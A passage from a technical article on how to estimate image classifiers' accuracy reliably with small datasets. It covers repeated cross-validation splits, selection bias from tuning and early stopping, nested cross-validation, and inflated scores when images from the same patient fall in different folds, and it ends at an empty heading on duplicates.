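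Eve and colleagues suggest computing w after three to five splits and stopping if it is high. In a simulation with 12,150 runs, no run in the top third for redundancy reached a gain of 10 within 20 splits. A low w is weaker evidence for continuing, because only about a third of the runs in the bottom third reached a gain of 7.

This check is difficult with very few images. With 200 images and 10% test sets, two random test sets share only two images on average, which is too few to estimate a correlation. Two rounds of 10-fold cross-validation avoid this problem because they provide two predictions for each of the 200 images. The check also doesn't work for AUROC, which has no error for a single image.

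### Why the margin can be smaller than the binomial one

A gain of 11.1 with 100-image test sets is equivalent to using 1,110 test images, more than the 500 in the dataset. This doesn't contradict the binomial margin, which applies to one fixed model, because repeated splits test many models.

Suppose half of the networks from a training procedure classify a blurred image correctly. Any one network is either right or wrong, but the average result over 20 networks will be near one half, so most of the noise from differences between networks disappears. The remaining noise comes from which images are in the dataset, since some datasets happen to contain more hard images than others. A fixed model gives the same answer every time it is tested on the same image, so there is no variation between networks to average out. In that case r = 1 and the gain stops at 1/t, the precision of testing the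 whole dataset once.

For 200 images, 90% accuracy and r = 0.5, unlimited repetition would reduce the margin of error from 4.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The smaller margin applies to the average of the cross-validated networks, not to the final network.

The sample gain also leaves out an important source of error. Some sets of 200 images produce better networks than others, and every network in a repeated cross-validation is trained on images from the same 200. Eve and colleagues subtract each network's true accuracy from its score, which removes this variation from their measure. The variation was large in their experiments, where the covariance between the scores of two splits was typically ten to a thousand times smaller after the subtraction. It still fully affects any estimate of how well the training procedure would do on other datasets. A gain of 11 from twenty splits therefore does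 not justify dividing a realistic margin of 6 to 8 points by √11. The gain is also measured relative to a single small test set, and one round of 10-fold cross-validation already achieves most of it.

### New splits or new random seeds

Many deep-learning studies use a single split and train several times with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the training images. This averages out variation between training runs, but not the effect of which images landed in the test set. If 3 of 20 test images have wrong labels, a network that classifies all three correctly loses 15 percentage points of accuracy, however many seeds the developer tries.

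In a simulated regression task with 100 training cases, Eve and colleagues compared training each model once on each of 20 new splits with training it 20 times on one split, using a different seed each time.

| Model | Gain, one split with 20 seeds | Gain, 20 new splits |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| ExtraTrees (200 decision trees) | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Small neural network | 2.1 | 6.7 |
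| Regression on random features | 2.3 | 9.3 |

Ridge regression has no randomness, so all 20 seeds give the same result. For the small neural network, about 55% of the test noise changed with the seed and 45% was common to all runs on the same split. Extra seeds can remove only the first part, so they can reduce the noise by a factor of at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2. The network had a single hidden layer of 32 units, and the seed-dependent share may be different for a fine-tuned convolutional network. But extra seeds can't remove the shared part for any model, because they don't change the test images. Since each new split requires a new training run anyway, it makes sense to change the seed at the same time.

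Neither approach can correct for cases missing from the dataset. If the 200 images include no examples of a rare form of the disease, no split will test the network on it, and the scores may agree closely yet all be too high.

Several splits can also reveal that a training procedure sometimes fails. When trained on 3,000 reviews, XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT on most individual splits, but it learned very little in a few runs, which pulled its average below BERT's. A single split correctly ranked BERT higher 24% of the time, and 20 splits did so 56% of the time. A developer who can train several networks and discard the failures may reasonably still prefer XLM-RoBERTa, but a single split would probably not reveal this trade-off.

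Using more splits helps more with picking the better of two networks than with showing that the difference is statistically significant. On datasets of 500 patches, MobileNetV2 was truly about 4 points more accurate than WideResNet101. One split ranked them correctly in 78% of runs, and 20 splits did so in all 50 runs. Yet Nadeau and Bengio's corrected test, whose correction term does not shrink as splits are added, found a significant difference in only 10% of those 50 runs.

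### What one lucky split can do

A heart study shows how much results can depend on the choice of a single test set. In *Can atrial fibrillation ablation outcomes be properly predicted with electrocardiography*, Vermeer, Post and colleagues (2026) trained deep networks on the electrocardiograms of 865 patients who had undergone ablation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat by scarring small areas of tissue. The networks had to predict which patients would need a second procedure, and 163 did. The researchers tested the networks on nine outer folds and used only the remaining data to decide when to stop training.

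The overall AUROC was 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. The nine folds scored 0.52, 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.54, 0.63, 0.64, 0.61 and 0.61. A team that tested on only one random ninth of the patients could therefore have reported an almost useless network (0.52) or a promising one (0.71). Vermeer and colleagues point out that the promising result would be much more likely to be published. Readers could not tell that eight other test sets of the same size would have given lower scores.

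Sampling alone could explain the spread between folds, which Vermeer and colleagues suggest reflects real differences between patients in how the electrocardiogram relates to the outcome. Each fold had about 96 patients, of whom about 18 needed a second procedure. By a standard approximation, an AUROC near 0.61 then has a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.08. The nine scores varied slightly less than that, with a standard deviation of 0.06. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to recognise a patient's sex, the scores varied less from fold to fold. Sampling would produce this difference too, because the AUROC was much higher, at 0.88, and the two groups were closer in size.

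The data were electrocardiograms, but the arithmetic is the same for images. Careful evaluation can also take a lot of computation. For each outer fold, the researchers combined eight networks and chose each from 20 training runs with different starting weights, which made 1,440 runs in all. That is practical for a small network on short recordings, but usually not for a large image network.

In *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, Vergeer (2026) used chemical measurements of 1,053 glass panels. Vergeer originally planned to set aside a test set and cross-validate on the rest, but the final result depended strongly on which panels were in the test set. Vergeer therefore re-split the entire dataset 21 times, as many as would run overnight, and reported the average and spread of the results.

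### One split or five when tuning a network

Buturović made the most direct comparison for small image datasets, examining how well a score obtained during tuning predicts later performance. The experiments used chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and photographs of benign and (pre)malignant skin lesions, with development sets of 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 images. AUROC on separate test sets of 21,348 X-rays and 2,003 skin photographs closely approximated each network's true AUROC.

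For each development set, an automatic search tried 50 combinations of hyperparameters. Buturović compared three ways of scoring them:

- a fixed holdout, with one 80/20 split for all 50 combinations
- a reshuffled holdout, with a new 80/20 split for each combination
- 5-fold cross-validation, with the same five folds for all combinations

A final network was then trained on the whole development set with the winning combination. Error was the absolute difference between that combination's score in the search and the final network's AUROC on the large test set. Each number below is an average over 25 paired runs.

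| Development images | X-rays, ResNet-18 | Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | X-rays, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 300 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| 3,000 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.011 |

Each number in the table is the reduction in error from using 5-fold cross-validation instead of the fixed holdout. Only the X-ray result for ResNet-18 at 300 images had a 95% interval that included zero. Absolute error cannot be negative, so the fixed holdout must have been off by at least 0.11 on average with 100 images, enough to make an AUROC of 0.75 look like 0.86. The 5-fold estimates were considerably better, but the table does not give their remaining error, so we cannot tell from it whether they were accurate.

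With 100 X-rays, the fixed holdout had 20 validation images, of which about five showed pneumonia. The search picked the combination with the best of 50 scores on those images, so the choice probably depended a good deal on luck. Cross-validation scores each combination on all 100 images. The reshuffled holdout did worse than the fixed one in 11 of 12 comparisons, perhaps because each combination was scored on a different split and some splits were easier than others.

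The comparison is limited as evidence about 10-fold cross-validation. Buturović tested five folds rather than ten, and cross-validation used about five times as much training as the holdout method. The holdout score also came from the same images that had guided the tuning, so the experiment does not show how cross-validation compares with an untouched test set. A score from such a set would be noisy at this size but free of that selection effect.

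The better estimates did not reliably lead to better networks. With 100 X-rays, ResNet-18's true AUROC was 0.051 higher after cross-validation than after the fixed holdout, but for skin lesions the difference was only 0.007. With 1,000 images or more, the differences were at most 0.005. On Tiny ImageNet, with 2,000 to 10,000 images, all three methods predicted the AUROC almost perfectly.

### When to set images aside

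Unlike cross-validation with any number of folds, a single held-out set tests the network that people will use. The ordinary binomial or Wilson interval therefore applies, as long as the weights don't change after the test. Many developers then retrain on all the images, so the result describes a network they have replaced.

A held-out set is also harder to reuse by accident. Someone who runs cross-validation after every change to a network sees the test scores each time and can hardly avoid being guided by them. A held-out set can be kept by a colleague, or in a folder that the training code cannot reach, until the work is finished. This protection ends once somebody looks at the result, changes the network and tests again on the same set.

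A small dataset has few images to spare for a held-out test set. With 200 images, holding out 40 leaves 160 for training and tuning, and gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points at 90% accuracy. Holding out 100 reduces the margin to about 6 points but leaves only 100 for training and tuning. With 1,000 images, holding out a fifth gives a margin of 4.2 points, and with 5,000 it gives 1.9. Losing training data also usually hurts less at these larger sizes, because the learning curve has begun to flatten.

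Buturović argues against an extra held-out set for small datasets because moving images between parts cannot make up for having too few. This is true of noise, but a held-out set also guards against the developer's own choices, and Buturović's experiments used large separate test sets to measure the error in the tuning scores.

With a few hundred images, it is therefore usually better to cross-validate on all of them, preferably for several rounds, and to fix the training procedure before looking at any test scores. With a few thousand, setting aside 500 to 1,000 images does little harm, and the developer can still cross-validate on the rest. For datasets between these sizes, the choice depends on whether the developer needs to evaluate the training procedure or one particular network.

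## What if the same folds are used to tune the network?

The advice to fix the training procedure before looking at any test scores is hard to follow. Most developers try several learning rates, compare a few architectures, or keep the weights from whichever epoch (one pass through the training images) did best on the left-out fold. If they then report the cross-validated accuracy of the best-scoring version, that figure partly reflects chance success on those particular images. This error, called selection bias, pushes the score upward, whereas sampling error can raise or lower it.

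### How far the best score exceeds the truth

Suppose 20 candidate networks all have a true accuracy of 75%, and each classifies 100 independent images. The standard error of each score is 4.3 percentage points. If the 20 scores are independent, the highest will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or about 8 points, above 75%, so the developer will report about 83% for a network that is no better than the other 19.

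In practice the scores are correlated, because all the candidates classify the same images. As in a paired comparison of two networks, luck that all the candidates share does not affect which one scores highest. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table shows the result for 100 images and a true accuracy of 75%.

| Candidates | Excess if independent | Excess if ρ = 0.8 |
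|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 5.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 8.1 points | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 9.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 10.9 points | 4.9 points |

The first few candidates add most of the bias. With 1,000 images instead of 100, every number in the table would be about a third as large. The bias is also smaller when one candidate is truly much better than the rest, since it would be chosen without any luck.

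### Tests on data with nothing to learn

Selection bias is easiest to see when the labels are unrelated to the data, because the true accuracy is then 50% whichever settings the developer chooses. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) simulated gene-expression datasets with 40 cases, half in each class, and 6,000 features of pure noise. They tuned a shrunken centroids classifier, which assigns each case to the class with the more similar average profile, by picking the setting with the lowest 10-fold cross-validation error. The chosen setting's cross-validated error averaged 37.8%, but the classifier was wrong half the time on 20,000 new cases. A support vector machine tuned by leave-one-out cross-validation had an estimated error of 41.7%. For both classifiers, the estimated error was more than 20 percentage points too low in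 over a fifth of the datasets.

Varma and Simon then repeated the entire search inside an outer round of cross-validation, so that the cases used for testing had no influence on the settings. For shrunken centroids the average error was now 54.2%, which is slightly too pessimistic. They attributed this to training on 39 cases instead of 40, but one more case can't help when the features are noise. A more likely cause is the effect behind Kohavi's iris example, where leaving one case out of a balanced dataset makes the classifier favour the other classes. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Stone had already defined the same nested procedure in 1974, and Varma and Simon's paper is important because it measured how large the bias can be.

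Varoquaux ran a similar test on real brain scans of one person looking at faces and places. He swapped the labels in every second session, so that the scans should not predict them. He then tried almost 50 standard pipelines, combining two types of classifier with different amounts of smoothing and different numbers of selected voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan). The best score was 52% with all 12 sessions, 57% with six and 71% with four.

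Selection bias explains only part of the 71%. The average score over all the pipelines also varied noticeably between subsets of sessions, which Varoquaux attributes to sampling noise or changes in the person's attention. But a researcher with only four sessions could not separate these effects, and could have published the 71% with a plausible description of the pipeline.

### Selecting features and tuning settings

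In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) investigated which steps cause the bias. They simulated datasets of 20 to 1,000 cases, split equally between two classes, with 50 features of random noise, and repeated each simulation 50 times. One algorithm combined a support vector machine with a method that removes the least useful features one at a time. A simpler algorithm used logistic regression on the ten features that differed most between the classes.

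Vabalas and colleagues found that K-fold cross-validation gave accuracies well above 50%, especially in small samples, and that the bias was still evident with 1,000 cases. In their K-fold condition, they selected the features and tuned the settings on all the data before splitting it into ten folds, so the result does not apply to a training procedure that starts afresh in every fold. When they repeated both steps within each fold, or used a separate test set, the accuracy did not differ significantly from 50% at 96.5% of the sample sizes.

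Vabalas and colleagues also tried moving only feature selection or only tuning inside the folds. With feature selection still done on all the data, accuracy was significantly above chance at every sample size for both algorithms. With only the tuning done on all the data, it was above chance at 56% of the sample sizes for the support vector machine and at 2% for logistic regression. Feature selection therefore caused most of the bias here, though they note that tuning could matter more for models that rely less on feature selection. With 100 cases, searching a finer grid of settings increased the bias for the support vector machine but not for logistic regression.

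A convolutional network trained from the same starting weights in every fold learns its features from the training images alone, so it avoids the larger of these two problems. The problem returns if the developer uses a pretrained network to turn each image into, say, 2,000 numbers, and then picks the most informative ones using all the labels, including those of the test images. In *Recommendations and future directions for supervised machine learning in psychiatry*, Cearns, Hahn and Baune (2019) simulated 500 cases with 3,000 features, only ten of them related to the outcome. Selecting features on the whole dataset before 10-fold cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.999. Selecting them within each fold gave 0.502, no better than chance.

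### The bias on real datasets

Tuning bias is usually smaller when the data contain a pattern to learn. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) ran 10-fold cross-validation on 13 benchmark datasets in two ways. They either tuned a classifier once on all the data and kept those settings for every fold, or tuned it again within each fold. Tuning on all the data made the error rate look lower on every dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, with a median of 0.2. The bias was largest on a breast-cancer dataset, but a smaller bias on a thyroid dataset still made an error rate of 4.3% look like 3.7%.

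Cawley and Talbot tuned only two hyperparameters, and their classifier was not a deep network, but the biases they found were often as large as the differences between competing algorithms. A bias of this size would rarely change a decision about whether a network is useful, but it could easily change which of two methods appears better in a paper.

Tuning too hard can also make the classifier itself worse. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot drew 1,000 simulated datasets of 64 cases and adjusted the settings step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validated error. On average, this error fell throughout the 100 steps, but the true error was lowest after 30 to 40 steps and then rose. After that, further tuning fitted the settings to peculiarities of the 64 cases in each dataset.

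### Choosing the epoch on the test fold

Early stopping is a form of tuning that is easy to overlook in deep networks. It ends training when the score on some validation images no longer improves, and the developer usually keeps the weights from the best epoch. As *Don't stop me now* (2026) points out, this effectively uses the validation score to choose one model from all those saved after each epoch. If the validation images are also the test fold, a developer who trains for 50 epochs is reporting the best of 50 scores.

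The bias is larger when the developer picks the best epoch separately for each fold than when all folds share one epoch. Suppose there are ten folds of 20 images, the true accuracy is 86%, and 50 epochs late in training are equally good, with a correlation of 0.9 between the scores of any two. The best epoch on each fold will then score about 5.5 points too high, and averaging the folds does not remove this bias because it affects all of them in the same direction. If the developer picks one epoch for all ten networks by their average score, the excess is only about 1.7 points, because the choice is based on 200 images instead of 20. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) recommends this second method, which it calls "collective early stopping", and describes it as more conservative. The method does reduce the bias, but some remains if the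 reported score comes from the same folds.

In *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025), Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues tested the effect on real data. They trained four convolutional networks on electroencephalograms (recordings of electrical activity in the brain) to recognise Parkinson's disease, dementia, or left and right fist movements. In the ordinary 10-fold version, they used the left-out people both to decide when to stop training and to score the network. In the nested version, they scored the network on the same left-out people but used a separate group to decide when to stop. They did this ten times for each test fold, with a different stopping group each time.

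The three tasks had ten test folds each. If early stopping on the test fold made no difference, the median nested score should be the higher of the two scores in about 15 of the 30 folds. The table shows how often it was higher.

| Network | Folds where the nested score was higher |
|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet (smallest) | 4 of 30 |
| EEGNet | 5 of 30 |
| DeepConvNet | 9 of 30 |
| T-ResNet (largest) | 8 of 30 |

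Part of this difference arose because the nested networks trained on 81% of the people instead of 90%, as the stopping group was no longer available for training. But the same pattern appeared when Del Pup and colleagues left out one person at a time, where the training sets differ by only one person. On the two disease tasks, the nested score was higher than the non-nested score for fewer than 10% of the people. That percentage somewhat exaggerates the effect, since a nested score cannot beat one that is already 100%. Leaving out one person is also an extreme case, because all of a person's recordings have the same diagnosis and early stopping can favour an epoch at which the network happens to predict that diagnosis more often.

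The choice of method also changed which network looked best. With one person left out and no separate group for early stopping, DeepConvNet had the highest median accuracy on the disease tasks, including 100% for Parkinson's disease. In the nested version, the much smaller ShallowConvNet came first. Similarly, Cawley and Talbot had found with other classifiers that a biased evaluation favours the methods most prone to overfitting during tuning. Early stopping on the test fold therefore makes even the ranking of networks unreliable.

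### Nested cross-validation step by step

Nested cross-validation treats tuning as part of training and repeats it for every test fold. The outer splits supply the test images, and inner splits of the remaining images are used to choose the settings. For 200 images, 20 combinations of settings, ten outer folds and five inner folds, it works as follows.

1. Put outer fold 1, with 20 images, aside. Nothing in steps 2 to 5 may use it.
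2. Divide the other 180 images into five inner folds of 36.
3. For each of the 20 combinations, train five networks, each on 144 images, and record the score on the remaining 36 after every epoch.
4. Average the five curves for each combination, and find the epoch at which the average is highest. Choose the combination with the highest peak, and note its epoch.
5. Go back to the original starting weights and train a new network on all 180 images with that combination, for that number of epochs.
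6. Let this network classify the 20 images of outer fold 1 once, and record its answers.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 for the other nine outer folds, with a new search each time.

The reported accuracy is the share of the 200 outer predictions that are correct. The peak scores from step 4 are too high because they were picked for being the highest, so they should not appear as results. To produce the final network, the developer runs steps 2 to 5 again on all 200 images.

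The ten searches may well choose ten different combinations of settings. This is acceptable because the reported accuracy describes the whole procedure, including the search. If both the chosen settings and the outer scores vary widely, the search is probably unstable, and a smaller one might do better.

Step 5 sets the training length without using the outer fold. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes the same approach, in which a first run with validation images finds the number of epochs and a second run adds those images to the training set. The extra images helped on two datasets and made little difference on most of the others. An epoch on 180 images contains 25% more weight updates than an epoch on 144, so the developer should decide beforehand whether to keep the number of epochs or the number of updates constant.

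A developer can also fix the number of epochs in advance. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) compared a fixed 300 epochs with early stopping in the inner folds, for two deep networks on one breast-cancer dataset. Early stopping generally reduced predictive performance. This suggests that early stopping is not always worth the complication, though the result may not carry over to images because those networks predicted survival times.

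### The cost in training runs

Step 3 takes 10 × 5 × 20 = 1,000 trainings, and step 5 adds ten more. If fine-tuning one network takes five minutes, the 1,010 trainings take about three and a half days on one graphics card. The computation quickly becomes a problem for larger models. Even for support vector machines, *Three-Class Emotion Classification for Audiovisual Scenes Based on Ensemble Learning Scheme* (2025) applied nested cross-validation to only five of nine classifiers because of the computation it required.

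A variant that needs less computation replaces the five inner folds with a single split of the 180 images, for example 144 for training and 36 for validation.

| Evaluation | Trainings | Do the test images influence the settings? |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold, all settings fixed | 10 | No |
| 10-fold, best of 20 combinations | 200 | Yes |
| Nested, one inner split | 210 | No |
| Nested, five inner folds | 1,010 | No |

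The faster variant needs only 5% more training than putting 20 combinations through ordinary 10-fold cross-validation, so the extra computation is a weak excuse for reporting the best combination's cross-validation score instead. However, 36 images are a noisy guide to the best settings, so this variant may often choose a mediocre combination. The outer score will reflect that if the developer uses the same kind of search to produce the final network. If only early stopping needs tuning, ten trainings are enough, each using 144 images for training, 36 to decide when to stop, and 20 for testing.

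Another shortcut is to tune on a few of the outer splits and use the result for all of them. Cawley and Talbot tested a common version that takes the median settings from the first five splits. It understated error rates by up to 1.0 percentage point. Some bias remained even in a simulation that kept test cases out of all tuning, because the median of five searches is more reliable than the single search used to tune a real final model.

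Nested cross-validation removes the selection bias but not the sampling error. Steinert, Ruf and colleagues (2024), in *A refined approach for evaluating small datasets via binary classification*, note that its result on small datasets still changes with the random seed, and they recommend repeating it with different splits. Repeating the less computationally demanding variant three times takes 630 trainings of a deep network, which may be a better use of computing time than a single run with five inner folds.

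### When every setting is fixed in advance

Plain 10-fold cross-validation has no selection bias if the developer chose every setting beforehand, because the scores then had no influence on the choice. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, concludes that the bias may also be negligible when comparing only a few stable models. For small samples, Cearns and colleagues suggest minimal tuning and leaving hyperparameters at their default values. A network with reasonable default settings and an unbiased accuracy estimate may be more useful than a tuned network whose accuracy is unknown.

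In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) compared nested and ordinary cross-validation with 12 algorithms on 115 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation generally selected an algorithm of practically the same quality as the one nested cross-validation selected. They accept that ordinary cross-validation gives a biased estimate of accuracy, so their argument applies to choosing a classifier, not to reporting how good it is. It also requires that the algorithms have relatively few hyperparameters. Deep networks often have more, and Buturović tuned ten for each image classifier.

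It is harder to tell whether the settings in a published study were fixed in advance. A methods section may list one learning rate and one architecture, but the researchers probably tried others first. Cawley and Talbot describe studies in which researchers tune interactively on all the data in a "preliminary study", then split the same data into folds and keep the settings constant. This practice produced the biases of 0.02 to 1.19 points. The statistician Boulesteix describes a related habit of trying several methods in cross-validation and presenting only the most accurate. Reshuffling the images after such tuning does not remove the bias, because the settings already suit these images.

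Settings copied from another paper are safe if that paper used different data, but if it used the same public dataset, they may have been chosen because they performed best on the same images.

Informal tuning is also difficult to nest. A program can repeat an automatic search in every outer fold, but a developer cannot forget the first fold's results before starting on the second. Developers can address this by doing the exploratory work on a different dataset and writing down the settings before the first run on the real one, or by keeping a held-out test set if there are enough images.

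If it is too late for either, the developer can at least report how many configurations they tried and estimate the bias. For 30 equally good configurations, 200 images and a true accuracy of 86%, the best score would be about 5 points too high if the scores were independent, and about 2 points too high if their correlation were 0.8. This bias is smaller than the 6 to 8 points of random error already in such a result, but it adds to that error and always makes the network look better.

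## What if related images fall in different folds?

Even a developer who fixes every setting in advance can get a score that is far too high, because a random shuffle assigns images to folds without regard to which patient they came from. If the collection of 200 photographs, with eight from each of 25 patients, is split randomly into ten folds, the training set contains on average more than six of the seven other photographs from the same patient as a given test photograph. The score then measures how well the network does on patients it has already trained on, although its users will apply it to new ones.

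Adding folds makes this worse. If each patient has two images, then for any test image, the other image from the same patient is in the training set about 80% of the time with five folds, 90% with ten, and always with leave-one-out. With three images per patient and ten random folds, only about one test image in a hundred doesn't have another image from the same patient in the training set.

### How a network recalls a label

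Training strengthens a network's response to any visual details that separate the labelled images, such as the outline of a skull, the tint of a stain or the grain of a tabletop, even if they are unrelated to the disease. Two slices from one patient share such details, so the network's late layers respond to both in nearly the same way, and its final layer gives both the same label. If all of a patient's images carry one diagnosis, that label is correct even if the network has learned nothing about the disease.

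Glavaški and Velicki (2022), in *More slices, less truth*, found this kind of signature in heart scans of 45 people. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort the slices into four groups, three with a heart condition and one healthy. The error rate was 2.1% when the test set was a random tenth of the slices. It was 46.8% when the test slices came from people who were not in the training data, though this figure is rough because that test set held just four people, one from each group. They then trained the same kind of network to identify which of the 45 people a slice came from, and its error rate was only 1.5%.

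### About 95% accuracy on meaningless labels

In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured the same error on larger datasets. They used brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, people with newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease, and healthy controls. From each scan they took the eight slices with the highest entropy, a measure of how varied the grey levels are. They trained three pretrained networks: a VGG16 with only its final layers unfrozen, and a VGG16 and a ResNet-18 with every layer unfrozen.

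The researchers evaluated each network with nested cross-validation twice, once with all of a person's slices in the same fold and once with the pooled slices assigned to folds at random. Their results are for five folds, although their methods section mentions ten. The table gives the range over the three networks.

| Dataset | People | Accuracy, people kept together | Accuracy, slices dealt at random |
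|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's (OASIS) | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's (ADNI) | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Alzheimer's (OASIS subsets) | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's (PPMI) | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's (Versilia) | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

For the last row, Yagis and colleagues gave each of the 200 people a random label, which nothing in the scans could predict. The networks still scored about 95% when slices from the same person were in both the training and test sets, and all the accuracy above 50% came from recognising people.

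The right-hand column hardly changes from row to row. It is as high for Parkinson's disease, where the networks were no better than chance on new people, as for Alzheimer's disease, where they had learned something. A score from slices assigned to folds at random therefore gives almost no information about whether the network can detect the disease. On the small OASIS subsets, accuracy on new people dropped by about 12 points on average, while accuracy with randomly assigned slices rose slightly, perhaps because 34 people are easier to tell apart than 200.

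Hon and Khan had earlier reported 96% accuracy on the same OASIS scans. Yagis and colleagues found slice-level splitting in the code published with that work. Their own VGG16 networks scored 94% and 97% with the same kind of split, and 66% when they kept each person's slices together.

The networks in this experiment also overfitted heavily to the training slices, with up to 100% accuracy on them. Yagis and colleagues accept that better training might have raised the accuracy on new people and narrowed the gap. Better training would not have changed the random-label result, because no network can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new people when the labels are random.

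### Why the gap can be 1 point or 55

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, made a similar comparison on the public collection of 3,064 brain-tumour slices from 233 patients and found a much smaller gap. They fine-tuned four networks to distinguish three tumour types, using five folds. Both versions of the split had the same number of slices of each tumour type in each fold. In the random version, 224 of the 233 patients had slices in more than one fold.

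| Network | Balanced accuracy, patients kept together | Balanced accuracy, slices dealt at random | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 4.3 (2.4–6.7) |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% | 4.6 (2.8–6.9) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 4.2 (2.4–6.3) |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 3.2 (1.4–5.3) |

The difference stayed between 3.1 and 4.7 points when Li and Oluwadare repeated the experiment with new splits and random seeds for two of the networks. The leak also made the networks' confidence look more trustworthy. For ResNet50, it reduced the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy from 3.2 percentage points to 0.3.

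Much of the contrast with the Alzheimer's and Parkinson's results is arithmetic. A network that is right 94% of the time on new patients can gain at most 6 points from a leak, while one at 50% can gain 50. Suppose the network recognises a share q of the test images and gets all of those right, and on the rest has its usual accuracy a for new patients. The leak then adds

q × (1 − a)

to the score, and q is the share of errors that disappear. Photographs of waste allow a further check, because there the same images and the same architecture produced both a small gap and a large one.

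Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, photographed 172 discarded objects, collecting 4,160 images in 23 classes. They compared a random split, which put photographs of 155 of the objects in both the training and the test set, with five-fold cross-validation that kept all photographs of an object in the same fold. Their main score was macro-F1, a measure of both missed and false detections, averaged over the classes. A pretrained MobileNetV3-L scored 100% on the random split and 97.9% on new objects in the cross-validation, a gap of about 2 points. The same architecture trained from random weights scored 98.2% and 79.5%, a gap of almost 19 points.

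The next table shows the share of errors that disappeared in each case. The figure for Yagis and colleagues is calculated from the three networks' average.

| Study and task | Score on new patients or objects | Score with the leak | Errors that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yagis and colleagues, Parkinson's (PPMI) | 48% | 95% | 90% |
| Yagis and colleagues, Alzheimer's (ADNI) | 68% | 96% | 87% |
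| Glavaški and Velicki, heart disease | 53% | 98% | 96% |
| Jahan and colleagues, waste, from random weights | 80% | 98% | 91% |
| Jahan and colleagues, waste, pretrained | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Li and Oluwadare, tumour type, ResNet50 | 94% | 98% | 70% |
| Li and Oluwadare, tumour type, EfficientNet-B0 | 93% | 97% | 56% |

The gap in points varies more than twentyfold, but the leak cut the measured errors by more than half every time. This comparison is inferred from the published scores and mixes different measures and designs. Still, it suggests that a leak that raises accuracy from 94% to 98% is not mild, because it would badly mislead readers who care about errors into expecting a 2% error rate instead of 6%.

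Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, give more direct evidence that weak signals gain most. They used ridge regression, not deep networks, to predict three traits from maps of brain connections, and deliberately duplicated 20% of the participants. The correlation between predicted and true values rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for age, from 0.30 to 0.44 for a reasoning test, and from 0.01 to 0.29 for attention problems, which the brain maps could barely predict without the duplicates. Each rise closed 20% to 28% of the gap to a perfect correlation.

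The leak removed a smaller share of the errors for the tumour types than for Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease. One reason may be that Li and Oluwadare trained for 10 epochs, while Yagis and colleagues trained for 50, which leaves more time to fit details of individual people. Those details may also help the network less when the disease signal is strong. Neither study tested these explanations.

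Li and Oluwadare tried to isolate the effect of recognising patients. They kept the test slices fixed and expanded the training set with either other slices from the test patients or the same number of slices of the same tumour type from other patients. The test patients' slices raised ResNet50's balanced accuracy by 5.9 points in one fold and 0.2 in another, and DenseNet121's by 4.5 and 1.9 points. Only the 5.9-point gain remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the gain did not grow steadily with the number of test patients whose slices were in the training set. Slices from one patient also share a scanner and a tumour position, so the experiment cannot show whether the networks used these or features of the patient.

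The gap also shrinks when the related images are less alike. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, studied photographs of both eyes of 3,332 patients. They added the left-eye photographs of 362 test patients to the training set in place of 362 other left-eye photographs, then tested on the same patients' right eyes. Over three random seeds, the average AUROC on those right eyes was 1.2 points higher than for a network trained on neither eye. The advantage disappeared on patients who were new to both networks. The effect was not significant in the one seed they tested for significance, and the two networks trained for slightly different lengths of time. A small effect is plausible because a left eye is not a near-copy of a right eye, and many patients have a disease in only one eye.

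Freezing the network limits the leak but does not remove it. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) used 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people, some with leukaemia. A pretrained network with fixed weights converted each image into 1,280 numbers, and two simple classifiers were trained on those numbers. AUROCs were about 0.92 with random folds and 0.88 when each person's cells were kept in the same fold. Albzour expects a larger gap when all of a network's layers are fine-tuned, but did not test this.

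### Duplicates and merged collections

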